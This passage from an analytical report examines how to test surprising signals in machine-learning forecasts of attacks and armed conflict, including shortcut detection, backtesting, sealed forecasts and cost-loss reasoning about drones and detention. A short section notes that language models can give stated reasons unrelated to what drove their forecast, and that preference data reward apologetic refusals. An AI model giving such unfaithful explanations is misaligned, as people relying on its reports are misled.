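The method then had to find the shortcuts with no prior information about them. It silenced short pieces of each clip to see which ones affected the classifier, and kept the tenth that affected it most. Six audio-language models described these pieces, and another language model looked for descriptions that recurred within a class. A description counted only if at least three of the six models supported it.

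The method identified laughter, male speech and speaking, three of the four learned shortcuts. For birds and wind, it gave only the label "continuous sound". It didn't detect a clock for the dog classifier, which had not learned to use one, or any of the extra sounds for the five classifiers trained without them.

That is a good result, but it is weak evidence that the method raises no false alarms. For the applause classifier trained without laughter, the method also listed an explosion, a beep and crowd noise. It had misdescribed the applause itself as an explosion. The beep may have come from music that the editing had cut short, since half of the 30 applause clips had music labels. Bolaños and colleagues consider finding such unplanned cues a strength. Someone who didn't know which sounds the researchers had planted would have had to investigate all three.

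*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) adds a test of whether a text classifier uses each suspected cue. In the paper's main task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The word "never" is a possible shortcut because the odds of a contradiction in the training data are 2.86 times as high when the word appears.

A language model reads 5,000 training examples without the answers and proposes surface patterns, each written as a small program that returns yes or no. Statistical tests, with Benjamini and Hochberg's correction for the number of tests, select the patterns that are associated with the same answer in two separate parts of the data. A language model then rewrites examples to remove the pattern but keep the meaning, for instance by changing "he never eats meat" to "he is a vegetarian". If the classifier's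 probability for the associated answer drops, the classifier was using the pattern or something else that the edit removed.

Of the ten patterns that passed the statistical tests, BERT, a widely used language network, relied on nine. RoBERTa, a later version with improved training, relied on six, although both had learned from the same examples. Neither network used one pattern with an odds ratio of 10.01, which is high enough to rank near the top of any list. The two networks are therefore like models A and B in the invented country, because nobody could tell from the data alone which cues each had learned.

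Ravuru and Srivastava also tested their method on a task where they expected to find no shortcuts. They trained BERT to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, then tested 13 words or patterns that were strongly associated with the answer. Removing them lowered the predicted probability by less than one percentage point on average, so none counted as a shortcut. This shows that the method doesn't classify every strong association as a shortcut, though they tried it on only one network and one training run.

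The film reviews also show that testing a model by removing a single cue can understate how much it depends on a group of related cues. The edits preserved the mood of each review, so BERT could still use other words. Similarly, a forecast that relied on a dozen variables that track the season might hardly change if an analyst removed one.

The edits can also change the right answer, as six of 100 did in one check. Patterns often occur together and the method removes them together, so it may overestimate each one's effect. It also can't find a cue that nobody can write as a yes-or-no program, such as a general style of writing. Even so, Ravuru and Srivastava used the patterns to retrain BERT and raised its accuracy from about 52% to 65% on a test designed to penalize reliance on shared words.

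### Models that people can read

Another option is to build a model that people can read without a separate explanation. Advocates such as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin point out that any explanation of a complicated model must be wrong in some cases, because one that was always right would be the model itself. For example, a decision tree that imitates a neural network, like those Trustee produces, can leave out a cue that matters in rare cases. A readable model shows every cue it uses, and people can change it. The readable pneumonia model that revealed the asthma pattern was also slightly better at ranking patients than a random forest.

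One objection to readable models is that they need inputs that mean something. Age and heart rate do, but a single pixel in an X-ray doesn't, and neither does byte 49 until an expert works out what it contains. Another objection is that even a short, readable formula can mislead. Someone who read Model D, 50 + 20m − 10c, might conclude that more carbon dioxide means fewer attacks, although in the records more carbon dioxide always came with more attacks. The formula shows exactly how the model makes its forecasts, which is valuable, but it doesn't show how attacks arise.

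In *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)*, Iacus, Qi and colleagues (2025) try to give a neural network some of the benefits of a readable model. DynAttn forecasts deaths in armed conflicts one to twelve months ahead, along with the probability of at least 25 deaths in a country or at least one in a small grid cell. They report that it was consistently more accurate than the alternatives they tried, including the official forecasts of the Violence Early-Warning System, which supplied the data.

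DynAttn multiplies each input by an adjustable number called a gate, which can't be negative. Training adds a penalty for large gates:

penalty = λ × [α × (sum of the gates) + (1 − α) × (sum of the squared gates)]

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty and α sets the balance between its two parts. A gate stays away from zero only if its input improves the forecast enough to offset the penalty, so most weak inputs end up with gates near zero, and a user can list the remaining inputs.

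The gates have the same problem with overlapping inputs as the earlier scores. If two inputs carry identical information, one gate of 1 and one of 0 can have the same effect as two gates of 0.5. The plain sum is 1 in both cases, but the sum of squares is 1 in the first and 0.5 in the second, so the penalty favours splitting the value between the two gates, and both inputs look weaker. The size of a gate can also be misleading because the network multiplies each input again in the next step. A gate of 0.5 followed by a weight of 2 has the same effect as a gate of 1 followed by a weight of 1.

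It therefore helps that Iacus and colleagues also report ablations and elasticities. An ablation removes an input and measures how much worse the forecasts become. An elasticity is the percentage by which a forecast changes when an input rises by 1%.

Ablations can also mislead. In the invented country, developers who removed carbon dioxide and retrained the model would see no loss of accuracy, because the model could use the month instead. The same would happen if they removed the month and kept carbon dioxide. Each input would look useless, yet removing both would raise the average squared error from 0 to 100. Developers therefore need to remove related inputs as a group as well as one by one.

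Iacus and colleagues found that recent fighting in the same place and nearby contributed most to the forecasts, while slow-changing conditions in a country added little to forecasts over short periods. This helps in deciding which data to collect, but it doesn't show that slow-changing conditions matter little for war. If poverty makes a war more likely, much of its effect is already reflected in last month's deaths, so the analysis counts that effect as part of the contribution of recent fighting.

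They also describe climate stress as a "primary driver" in some regions, which could mean that the forecasts there depend heavily on climate data or that drought causes the fighting. Ablations and elasticities can support the first claim but not the second, because drought follows the seasons, as do many other things.

### Reasons that a language model gives

A language model can give readable reasons for its forecast, but those reasons may not be what produced it. Suppose an officer gives a model a report on a district, and it puts the chance of an attack at 70%, citing heavy traffic on the main road. That reason is more text from the same model. Even if the traffic was heavy and heavy traffic often precedes attacks, the 70% may have come from something else in the report.

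The officer can test this with edits like those in UNMASK. She deletes the traffic from the report and asks for the forecast several more times, because the answers vary. If the forecasts stay near 70%, the traffic probably had little effect. If changing the date from July to January lowers them to 40%, the model was relying on the season, which was missing from its explanation.

An unchanged forecast doesn't prove that the stated reason was false. If the report also mentions a fuel shortage or a crowded market, the model could still infer the traffic. She would have to remove all the related facts together, as with the month and the gas.

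Explanations that read well also warrant caution, because developers often train language models to produce answers that people prefer. Ravuru and Srivastava searched for surface patterns in RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers that developers use to test the models that score such answers. Among the maths problems, preferred answers were more likely than rejected ones to open in the style of a teacher. Among the safety questions, they were more likely to be apologetic refusals, with an odds ratio of 161.

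The study examined only the preference data and did not test whether any model had learned these patterns. But a language model trained on similar preferences could learn to give reasons that sound careful, whether or not those reasons affected its forecast. If two models give the same probability, the officer shouldn't trust one more because its reasons are better written.

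## How to test whether a signal is real

Explanation methods describe a model, so they can't establish whether carbon dioxide really precedes attacks. Analysts have to compare forecasts with events under conditions where a false signal should fail. No single test can distinguish between all five explanations for a surprising indicator, so analysts need several tests, and it makes sense to start with the ones that take the least effort.

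| Test | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over past attacks and the calendar | A proxy for the season, the trend or recent attacks | Chance and leakage |
| Training only on the past, with a gap | Leakage from later events | Inputs that someone revised afterwards |
| New places | Chance and local recording habits | Proxies and habits that both places share |
| Negative controls | Faults that also affect unrelated measurements | Faults that affect only the real signal |
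| Removing the indicator | The idea that the model needs it | Why the model needs it |
| Sealed forecasts | Chance, leakage and tuning with hindsight | Proxies and recording habits |

### Beating past attacks and the calendar

Violence tends to recur in the same places, so past violence is a hard baseline to beat. In *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025), Simon Polichinel von der Maase of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) measured how well it predicts future violence on its own. He used HydraNet, a neural network whose only inputs are monthly deaths from three types of violence in squares about 55 km wide. HydraNet processes the monthly maps in order, then forecasts the next 36 months.

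He compared HydraNet with a rule that forecasts no change and with the 2020 version of VIEWS, the early-warning system whose data DynAttn used. VIEWS combines past violence with data on protests, geography, the economy and political institutions. The table gives average precision in Africa. To calculate it, the analyst ranks all cases by forecast risk, notes the precision at each event down the list, and averages those figures. If the only two events rank first and fourth, the average precision is (1 + 0.5)/2, or 0.75.

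| Type of violence | No change | VIEWS | HydraNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting that involves a government | 0.13 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Fighting between other armed groups | 0.04 | 0.047 | 0.134 |
| Attacks on civilians | 0.06 | 0.138 | 0.162 |

Guessing would score about 0.005. HydraNet had the highest average precision for all three types, but its probabilities were less accurate. For fighting that involves a government, the average squared gap between its forecast probabilities and the outcomes was 0.009, compared with 0.005 for VIEWS and 0.007 for the no-change rule.

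These results don't prove that economic and political data are useless, because HydraNet also learns differently from VIEWS. A fairer test would be to add those data to HydraNet and check whether its forecasts improve.

*The Currents of Conflict* (von der Maase, 2025) reports a similar result with a different method, which estimates smooth trends in past violence and extends them into the future. The method's average precision over 36 months was 0.270. Only the best combination of VIEWS models, which used hundreds more inputs, did slightly better overall, and it did worse in the first three months. Both papers tested their models on years that were already over, so neither is a prospective test.

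Von der Maase suggests that past violence is itself a proxy for things nobody measures every month in every district, such as a failing ceasefire or a breakdown of local authority.

A new indicator can also look useful because it is compared with a weak baseline. Python, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting non-state terrorism worldwide*, forecast whether terrorists would attack each of 26,551 squares in a given week. The data ran from 2002 to 2016 and gave about 21 million cases, each covering one square for one week. The models used 14 inputs about past attacks and 20 about local and national conditions, such as population, roads and lights visible at night. The best models had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.97, depending on the region. In most of the 13 regions, models with all the inputs did better than benchmarks that used only past attacks.

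This seems to conflict with von der Maase's results, though he forecast a different kind of violence by the month. The benchmarks may explain part of the difference, because they were autoregressive models of order one and two, which normally look back only one or two periods. A longer record would also show which squares are dangerous year after year. That may be much of what population and roads contributed, since a population figure from 2000 can't distinguish one week from the next.

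In *Predicting Terrorist Attacks in the United States using Localized News Data*, Krieg and colleagues object to this kind of evaluation because a model covering a large region can score well by identifying where attacks happen, even if it can't predict when. They give the example of a rule that forecasts an attack every day in the five states with the most attacks and never anywhere else. They report its AUROC as 0.733, though the counts in their table imply about 0.68. Either value is better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, but the rule scores only 0.5 within any one state because its forecast there never changes.

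The scores of Python and colleagues also look less impressive on a measure that accounts for false alarms. About 99.8% of their cases had no attack. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is nearly the same as average precision, was 17% to 51% in the three regions with the most frequent attacks, but only 0.2% to 2% in the five with the fewest. In Central Asia, the best model scored only about 1.4%, although that was about 63 times as high as guessing.

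Analysts also need to check whether luck could explain a gain over the baseline. Suppose adding carbon dioxide lowers the squared error by an average of 0.010 over 24 test months, and the monthly improvement has a standard deviation of 0.04. The standard error is 0.04/√24, or about 0.008. If the months are independent, a useless indicator would do at least this well about 11% of the time.

### Training only on the past

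A test should give the model only what a forecaster would have had on the day. The usual procedure is as follows:

1. Train the model on data up to a certain date.
2. Leave a gap.
3. Forecast the following period and record the errors.
4. Move the date forward, retrain, and repeat.

The length of the gap depends on the inputs and the forecast. Suppose each case uses carbon dioxide from the previous 14 days to forecast whether an attack will occur in the seven days starting on the case's date. The last training case must be at least seven days before the first test case so that its outcome is known when the first test forecast is made. A gap of 21 days also ensures that the two cases share no days. If officials take a month to confirm attacks, the analyst should add another month to the gap.

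A gap between the training and test periods doesn't help if someone has since revised the old inputs. Analysts need copies of the data as they stood on each date, which many organisations don't keep. Analysts also know what happened in the test years, which can influence which models they try.

Krieg and colleagues took some, but not all, of these precautions. They used daily news data from February 2015 to December 2018 to forecast whether an attack would happen in a given state on a given day. For each of 283 themes and 148 types of event, they used the number of news items and their average tone, which gave 862 inputs. Their best model, a random forest, used averages over up to 14 previous days.

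| State | Days with an attack, out of 1,413 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 24 | 0.685 |
| California | 24 | 0.466 |
| Texas | 18 | 0.682 |
| Florida | 17 | 0.685 |
| Washington | 14 | 0.667 |

The researchers evaluated each state separately, chose the length of each averaging period using only training data, and removed training days that shared news with the test days. But they divided the period into five blocks and tested each block with a model trained on the other four, so only the model for the last block learned entirely from earlier days. In New York, the random forest scored 0.726 on the first block and 0.615 on the fifth. If the blocks are in date order, the lower score comes from the only test that resembles a real forecast, but each block contains few attacks, so the difference may be due to chance.

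The study compared the random forest with random guessing and three simpler programs that used the same news. It didn't include a model that used only past attacks or the calendar, so the news may have helped partly by carrying that information. News coverage often mentions recent attacks, and some attacks came in clusters, such as three in New York within five days in August 2016. Clusters probably don't explain everything, because the random forest also did well on many attacks that were far apart in time. The amount of news may also vary with the day of the week and the year, which would let the model use it to infer the date.

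The study reports a probability of 0.0001 or less that guessing would do as well in the four successful states. That overstates the evidence, because the researchers repeated the tests ten times on the same few attacks and compared the scores from all the runs. By a standard formula, chance alone typically moves an AUROC based on 14 attacks by about 0.08, so Washington's 0.667 is only about two standard errors above guessing. The researchers also reported 23 versions of their models in each state and picked the strongest from those results.

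Even if the scores are right, most warnings would be false alarms. If officials in New York accepted false alarms on 10% of quiet days, they would catch about 27% of attacks, and about one warning in 22 would be correct. These estimates assume that the model's risk scores follow bell curves of equal width on attack days and quiet days.

### Places and measurements where the signal should fail

Testing a model in a new place is most informative where the possible explanations for its signal predict different results. If carbon dioxide rose before attacks in a province where fighting peaks in summer, analysts could try the same model in a province where fighting peaks in winter. The model should fail there if carbon dioxide was only a proxy for the season, but not if it came from trucks. The analysts should not adjust the model first, because it could then learn the new province's seasons.

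A failure in a new place is harder to interpret than a success. When Krieg and colleagues added California's data to the training data for New York, the AUROC in New York fell by 0.232. On average, adding another state's data helped only in California. The warning signs may differ between states, or the models may have learned mostly noise. In eight states with only five to seven attacks each, two types of model did not do significantly better than guessing, even with training data from similar states.

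Passing the test in two provinces can also be misleading, because the signal may come from something they share, such as a season, an army or a news agency.

Analysts can test their method with a negative control, which is an indicator or outcome that should have no link to the one being studied, to see whether the method finds a link anyway. Chen and colleagues' portfolios based on ticker symbols were a negative control. For carbon dioxide, the control could be readings from a peaceful valley 500 km away. Exhaust from trucks near the target would not measurably reach the valley, but the season and the long-term rise in carbon dioxide would affect both places. If local readings improve the forecast by 0.040 on some measure and distant ones improve it by 0.038, local exhaust can explain very little of the gain.

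Analysts can also test whether the indicator predicts an outcome unrelated to attacks, such as goat theft. If satellites measure carbon dioxide more often over districts that officers suspect, the readings may predict everything officers record there. A link between carbon dioxide and goat theft would suggest that the readings reflect officers' attention rather than preparations for attacks.

A negative control works only if it is subject to the same sources of error as the real signal. For example, a valley with no army would not reveal an error caused by army vehicles. The control also has to be unrelated to what is being predicted, which can be hard to guarantee. Goat theft may be linked to insurgent activity, for instance, because insurgents might steal goats to feed their fighters.

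Removing an indicator from the full model and retraining shows whether it adds anything to the other inputs. The result can differ from that of adding the indicator to a baseline. For example, carbon dioxide might improve a forecast based on past attacks but add nothing once the model also has traffic reports. Krieg and colleagues removed the inputs in four groups and found that only the number of news items about each type of event helped in every case. In some states, including California, removing a group improved the forecast. If removing carbon dioxide makes no difference, the organisation can stop paying for the measurements, even if the signal is real.

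### Sealed forecasts

In a prospective test, analysts record their forecasts before the events happen. They also have to choose the model, the area, the time window and the definition of an attack in advance. Otherwise, they may argue over what counts as a hit, as with Raven Sentry's warning about Jalalabad.

Sealing the forecasts prevents two further problems. Commanders who see a warning may change the result by stopping the attack, or by searching harder and recording more attacks. Analysts could also reveal only the forecasts that came true. To prevent this, they can put all the forecasts in one file and publish only its hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. When the test ends, they release the file so that anyone can check it against the hash.

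The VIEWS team has organised two public competitions to forecast future events. In one, researchers forecast changes in the number of deaths from armed conflict in Africa from October 2020 to March 2021. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) report in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* that most of the models did worse on common measures than a rule that always forecast no change. They still consider complex models the best individual tools for predicting changes in deaths. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War Can Be Partially Lifted* adds that models of how violence recurs and clusters did particularly well, even with very few inputs.

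In the other competition, 13 teams forecast the number of deaths in each month from July 2024 to June 2025. They had to submit by 23 June 2024, using data that ended in April, at least two months before the months they were forecasting. Hegre and colleagues describe all 24 entries in a paper meant to put the methods on record in advance, and PRIO put the forecasts on a public website. According to *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models*, which describes one entry, the organisers evaluate the forecasts as the outcomes become known.

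The entries had to beat simple benchmarks, including one that forecast zero deaths everywhere and another that repeated the number from April. The organisers later added a benchmark that used a country's past 12 monthly totals as the range of likely outcomes, but they don't use it for scoring because the teams didn't know about it from the start. One team had already entered a similar model that used only each country's recent deaths.

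About 87% of monthly totals for countries are zero, so a forecast of zero is usually right. To reward forecasts that also warn of rare disasters, the organisers ask for a full range of possible outcomes and score it with the continuous ranked probability score:

score = ∫ [F(x) − H(x)]² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability of at most x deaths. H(x) is 0 if x is less than the actual number of deaths and 1 otherwise. Lower scores are better.

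Suppose that each month a country has a 10% chance of 100 deaths and a 90% chance of none. One team always forecasts zero, and another forecasts the true probabilities.

| Outcome | Score for always zero | Score for the true probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| No deaths | 0 | 1 |
| 100 deaths | 100 | 81 |
| Average over many months | 10 | 9 |

The true probabilities score better in the long run, but a forecast of zero scores better in nine months out of ten. If the months are independent, there is a 28% chance that a whole year passes without any deaths, and the worse forecast would then win the competition.

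Hegre and colleagues therefore also asked for forecasts of each year from 2018 to 2023, and planned to give these about as much weight as the forecasts for the year that had not happened yet. This provides more data, but the teams could have known what happened in those years. The scores for the new year also depend on preliminary death counts, which may change. The organisers planned to publish a full evaluation in autumn 2025.

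### How many warnings a test needs

A sealed test of one weak indicator can take years. Suppose attacks normally occur in 10% of weeks, and analysts claim that they occur in 20% of the weeks with a carbon dioxide warning. The number of warned weeks needed is approximately

n = [(z(α) × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z(β) × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

where p₀ is the normal rate and p₁ is the claimed rate. The value of z(α) sets the risk of accepting a useless signal. It is 1.645 for a 5% risk in a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase. The value of z(β) sets the power, the probability of detecting a real signal of the claimed strength. It is 0.842 for 80%. This gives

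n = [(1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4) / 0.1]² ≈ 69

At one warning a month, the test would take nearly six years. The formula approximates the number of attacks with a smooth bell curve, although attacks come in whole numbers. An exact calculation gives 78 warnings, or six and a half years, and the signal passes if attacks follow at least 13 of them.

The formula gives very different answers for weaker and stronger signals.

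| Normal rate | Claimed rate after a warning | Warnings needed | Time at one a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 253 | 21 years |
| 10% | 20% | 69 | Nearly 6 years |
| 10% | 30% | 20 | 1 year 8 months |
| 65% | 70% | 548 | 46 years |

The last row uses the 70% precision reported for Raven Sentry's strongest warnings and assumes that attacks were very common. An exact calculation shows that if the normal attack rate had been 10%, five warnings would have been enough for the test, and the signal would have passed if attacks followed at least three of them.

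The normal rate has to come from comparable weeks. If most warnings come in summer, when attacks occur in 20% of weeks anyway, a useless signal will appear to double the risk. If analysts have to estimate the normal rate from an equal number of comparable weeks without warnings, they need about 157 weeks of each kind.

Watching more places shortens the test, but often by less than the number of places suggests. Ten districts with one warning each per month would produce 69 warnings in seven months. But one offensive can reach several districts at once, so the outcomes are not independent. If outcomes in the same month have a correlation of 0.2, the analysts need 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8, times as many warnings, which is about 194 and would take over 19 months.

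Analysts also have to decide in advance when to stop testing. If they check after every warning and stop at the first good result, the risk of accepting a useless signal rises above 5%. For example, a signal would pass a 5% test if attacks followed both of its first two warnings, because that would happen with a useless signal only 1% of the time. But a useless signal that didn't pass then would get another chance to pass by luck after each later warning.

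Passing a prospective test shows that the forecasts worked during that period, but the test must also include a good baseline to show that carbon dioxide is more than a proxy. Patrols may still be more likely to find attacks where warnings occur, even if they haven't seen the warnings.

### When nobody can run an experiment

In an experiment, analysts would change the suspected cause at random and check whether attacks changed. They can't send convoys to random valleys, but an accident sometimes has a similar effect. For example, if a landslide closes the road into one valley and leaves a similar valley open, analysts can compare attacks in the two.

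| Valley | Attacks in the year before | Attacks in the year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road closed | 12 | 6 | −6 |
| Road open | 10 | 9 | −1 |

Attacks fell by five more where the road closed. The comparison removes the effect of anything that affected both valleys equally, such as a hard winter. If carbon dioxide also fell, this would support the idea that vehicles bring both the gas and the fighters, but not that the gas causes attacks. To test that, analysts could check whether attacks rise near a new brick kiln that raises carbon dioxide without bringing fighters.

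These numbers are too small to settle the question. If attacks occur independently, the standard error of the difference is √(12 + 6 + 10 + 9), or about 6, so a difference of five could easily be due to chance. The landslide may also have kept patrols out of the valley, leaving fewer people to record attacks. Natural experiments are convincing only if the accident affected attacks in no other way, and analysts usually have to argue for this from local knowledge.

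A relationship that stays the same in very different settings is also some evidence of a cause. Python and colleagues found that both the size and direction of the link between democracy and terrorism varied considerably between regions, so democracy is unlikely to have one simple effect everywhere. By contrast, more armed conflict was associated with a lower predicted risk of terrorism in all but one region.

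But a relationship can also hold across regions because the same definition was used in all of them. Python and colleagues counted only attacks outside warfare, so their definition of terrorism may have excluded some violence in war zones, which could produce part of the same pattern in every region. A real cause can also have different effects in different places, as some of the supposed causes did in Machlanski and colleagues' study.

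Testing a proposed mechanism's further predictions gives better evidence. If trucks explain the carbon dioxide, carbon monoxide should rise too, the rise should appear downwind of places where fighters gather, and there should be no rise before attacks by fighters who came on foot. Suppose each prediction has a 90% chance of being true if trucks are the explanation and a 30% chance if they aren't. If the predictions are independent, each one that holds triples the odds that trucks are the explanation. Starting odds of 1 to 20 would become 27 to 20, a probability of 57%, if all three held. If one failed, the odds would be about 1 to 16, only slightly better than at the start.

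This works only if the analyst makes the predictions before seeing the data, and if the data could show that the mechanism is wrong. Python and colleagues expected densely populated places to attract terrorists because news of an attack spreads more easily there. In most regions, their model associated higher population density with lower risk. They suggest that terrorists may find cities hard to reach, which is plausible. But they acknowledge that many of their inputs fit more than one theory, so either result could have seemed to make sense. To test the new explanation, researchers could check whether attacks in a city increase after a new road makes it easier to reach.

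## Acting on a warning nobody can explain

Testing a weak indicator can take years, and commanders may have to respond to its warnings long before the test ends. The right response depends on how likely an attack is after a warning and how much harm the response would do if no attack was coming.

### Seven true warnings and 99 false ones

Suppose insurgents carry out ten attacks in 1,000 district-weeks (one district over one week). A carbon dioxide signal with 70% recall gives a warning before seven of the ten attacks. Its false-alarm rate is 10%, so it also gives a warning in 99 of the 990 quiet district-weeks.

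| | Attack | No attack | Total | Share with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 7 | 99 | 106 | 6.6% |
| No warning | 3 | 891 | 894 | 0.3% |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 | 1% |

Only about one warning in 15 comes before an attack. The signal is still informative, because an attack is about 20 times as likely in a district with a warning as in one without.

The same result follows from the odds:

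odds after a warning = odds before it × recall / false-alarm rate

The odds of an attack start at 10 to 990. The warning multiplies them by 0.7/0.1, or seven, which raises them to 0.071, a probability of 6.6%. A second signal that is equally good and independent of the first multiplies the odds by seven again, and the probability rises to 33%. With a third such signal, it reaches 78%. But a commander who waits for all three signals will get a warning before only 34% of attacks.

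Independence is hard to achieve. If carbon dioxide and road traffic both rise in the fighting season, the second warning mostly repeats the first, and the real probability stays much closer to 6.6%.

### When a response is worth its cost

The cost-loss rule compares the cost of a response with the loss it can prevent. If C is the cost, L is the avoidable loss and p is the probability of an attack, a response is worthwhile when

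p × L > C, or p > C / L

L includes only what the response would save. If an attack would kill 20 people and the response would save five of them on average, L is five lives.

Suppose moving a surveillance drone to a district for a week causes 2 units of loss, mostly because another place goes unwatched. If an attack is coming, the drone prevents 100 units of loss. Moving the drone is then worthwhile if the probability of an attack is above a threshold of 2/100, or 2%.

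| When the drone moves | Moves | Cost | Loss prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| To every district, every week | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| After each warning | 106 | 212 | 700 | 488 |

A signal that is wrong 14 times out of 15 can be well worth using, even if nobody knows why it works. But it only helps if watching a district costs between about 0.3 and 6.6 units. If watching costs less than that, it's worth watching every district even without a warning, and if it costs more, it isn't worthwhile even after one.

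Commanders can also allow for the possibility that the signal is useless, in which case a district with a warning has only the ordinary 1% risk. If they think there is a 60% chance that the signal is real, the probability of an attack after a warning is 0.6 × 6.6% + 0.4 × 1%, or 4.4%, which is still above the threshold. Moving the drone would be worthwhile if the signal had more than about an 18% chance of being real.

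All of this requires probabilities that match how often attacks happen. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety* compares a patient with a 0.1% chance of disease to one with a 30% chance. Neither patient's scan would count as "likely diseased", but a doctor would probably treat the two differently. According to the guide, getting such probabilities right is achievable in a laboratory. Keeping them right is much harder when conditions change, as they do in a war.

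### Detention and force

The calculation is very different if soldiers respond to each warning by detaining a man from the district. No attack would follow 99 of the 106 warnings. Even in the other seven weeks, they would probably detain the wrong man, because the warning is about a district, not a person. If 1,000 men live there and ten of them take part in the attack, a man chosen at random after a warning has a 6.6% × 1% chance of being an attacker, or about 1 in 1,500.

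If detaining an innocent man does half as much harm as detaining an attacker prevents, the threshold is 50%. The signal falls far short of that. Lethal force needs even stronger evidence, because soldiers can release a man they detained by mistake but can't undo a killing.

However, the rule can favour almost any action if the possible loss is large enough. If a commander feared an attack 2,000 times as harmful as a wrongful detention, the threshold would be 0.05%, and the rule would favour detaining men at random. Most people would reject that conclusion, partly because the detained men would be harmed to protect everyone else. The rule adds up harms and benefits but does not account for who bears the harms or whether anyone has the right to impose them.

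A cheap response can also lead to a harmful one. Suppose the drone's crew see men digging beside a road at night. If crews report such digging in 60% of the weeks before an attack but only 5% of quiet weeks, a report multiplies the odds of an attack by 12 and raises the probability from 6.6% to 46%. But a crew that knows about the warning may mistake farmers clearing a ditch for bombers. If such mistakes raise the share of quiet weeks with a report to 20%, a report raises the probability to only 18%. Commanders who still assumed 46% would count the warning twice, like the doctor who adds a patient's fall to a score that already includes it.

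To avoid this, commanders can sometimes send drones to districts without a warning and not tell the crews which are which.

### How analysts used Raven Sentry

The officers who ran Raven Sentry, the American warning system in Afghanistan, used it mainly for small steps of this kind. The Decoder reports that the system estimated the risk of attacks on district and provincial centres, and the likely number of casualties, from open sources such as news, social media, weather reports and commercial satellite images. It also used information about activity around mosques, religious schools, known meeting places and routes insurgents had used before.

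Attacks were more likely when the temperature was above 4°C, the moon's brightness was below 30% and it was not raining. These conditions were too common to justify a warning by themselves. The risk usually crossed the system's threshold only when several unusual signs appeared together, such as a political gathering and movement along an old infiltration route. Requiring several signs is a sensible way to reduce false alarms, provided the signs are reasonably independent.

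Analysts treated the warnings as fallible and used them to decide where to point spy satellites and which communications to intercept. The resulting images and intercepts could confirm or contradict a warning. The analysts also worked regular shifts in the operations centre. Colonel Spahr, who led the experiment, thought that officers trusted the system because they trusted the people running it. Such trust helps a new system gain acceptance, but it isn't evidence that the system's forecasts are accurate.

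The reported accuracy of 70% is probably the precision of the system's strongest warnings. The table shows how much difference that interpretation makes, assuming ten attacks in 1,000 district-weeks.

| Meaning of 70% | What would follow |
|---|---|
| The share of all forecasts that were right | 300 wrong forecasts, compared with ten from a rule that never warns |
| The share of attacks that had a warning | Warnings before seven of the ten attacks, with an unknown number of false alarms |
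| The share of warnings followed by an attack | Three false alarms for every seven correct warnings, with an unknown number of missed attacks |

The accounts do not explain how many strong warnings there were or how the team counted an attack that soldiers had prevented.

Spahr expects that faster warfare may force the American military to let machines make predictions, and perhaps order action, while people only monitor the results. Checking Raven Sentry's warnings with satellites and intercepts took time, so a faster system might have to do without those checks.

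### Warnings that prevent attacks

A useful warning can look like a false alarm if someone acts on it. Suppose the drone lets soldiers stop four of the seven attacks that had a warning. The records will then show only three attacks after 106 warnings, so precision appears to fall from 6.6% to 2.8%. Recall appears to fall from 70% to 50%, because three of the six recorded attacks had no warning. A reviewer might wrongly conclude that the signal was failing.

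If soldiers stopped all seven, districts with a warning would look safer than those without one. A model retrained on these records could learn that carbon dioxide is a sign of safety, much as the hospital models learned that asthma protects people from pneumonia.

An officer could just as easily make the opposite mistake and claim that every quiet week after a warning was an attack prevented. But 99 of the 106 warnings were false alarms, so those weeks would have been quiet anyway. Of the 103 quiet weeks in this example, soldiers prevented an attack in only four.

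The best way to separate the effect of the response from the quality of the warnings is to choose at random which warnings to respond to. This is easier to defend when there aren't enough drones for every warning, since some would get no response anyway. The difference in attacks between warnings with and without a response then shows what the response achieved, and the attacks that follow warnings without a response show how good the warnings are.

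Analysts would need about 390 warnings in each group of such a lottery to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 6.6% to 2.8%, with a 5% risk of a false positive. With 20 districts, that would take around seven years. They could learn faster by counting what the drones find, such as weapons or buried bombs, as well as attacks, but crews would have to search equally hard in districts without a warning to make the comparison fair.

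### Opponents who adapt

Spahr warned that America's opponents would learn to trick AI systems and corrupt their data. He compared this to Iraqi insurgents burning tyres to obscure the view from American aircraft, and to Vietnamese guerrillas digging tunnels to avoid being seen from the air.

How quickly a signal fails depends partly on what an opponent would lose by changing it. Insurgents could have avoided Raven Sentry's weather conditions by attacking under a bright moon, but soldiers would have seen them more easily. They would have lost almost nothing by changing what they posted on social media. An unexplained signal is hard to judge this way because nobody knows what the opponent would have to give up.

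Deliberate false alarms could also make the signal useless. Suppose insurgents light fires near carbon dioxide sensors in quiet districts and cause 300 extra false alarms. Only seven of 406 warnings, or 1.7%, would then come before an attack. That is below the 2% needed to justify moving the drone.

Insurgents can adapt without discovering the system. If soldiers keep stopping groups that travel by truck, the groups that walk will carry out a growing share of the remaining attacks. Insurgents may then copy whatever has worked recently, without knowing that anyone measured their trucks' exhaust.

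Keeping an indicator secret slows deliberate evasion but also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes, as happened with Google Flu Trends. One compromise is to let independent reviewers with security clearance see the indicators and the original data.

### Logs and expiry dates

To judge a signal that people are using, analysts need a log of every warning, including those nobody acted on. Each entry should record the probability, the district, the time window, the model version and the input values. It should also record who responded, what they did, what else they knew, and what happened. Analysts should also log the forecasts for districts without a warning, because they can't calculate recall without them.

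Analysts can use the log to check where warnings become less accurate. A decline in places where soldiers respond most may mean that the responses are working, while a decline where nobody responds suggests that the link itself is weakening. Neither check is as reliable as a lottery, because commanders tend to respond to the warnings that worry them most.

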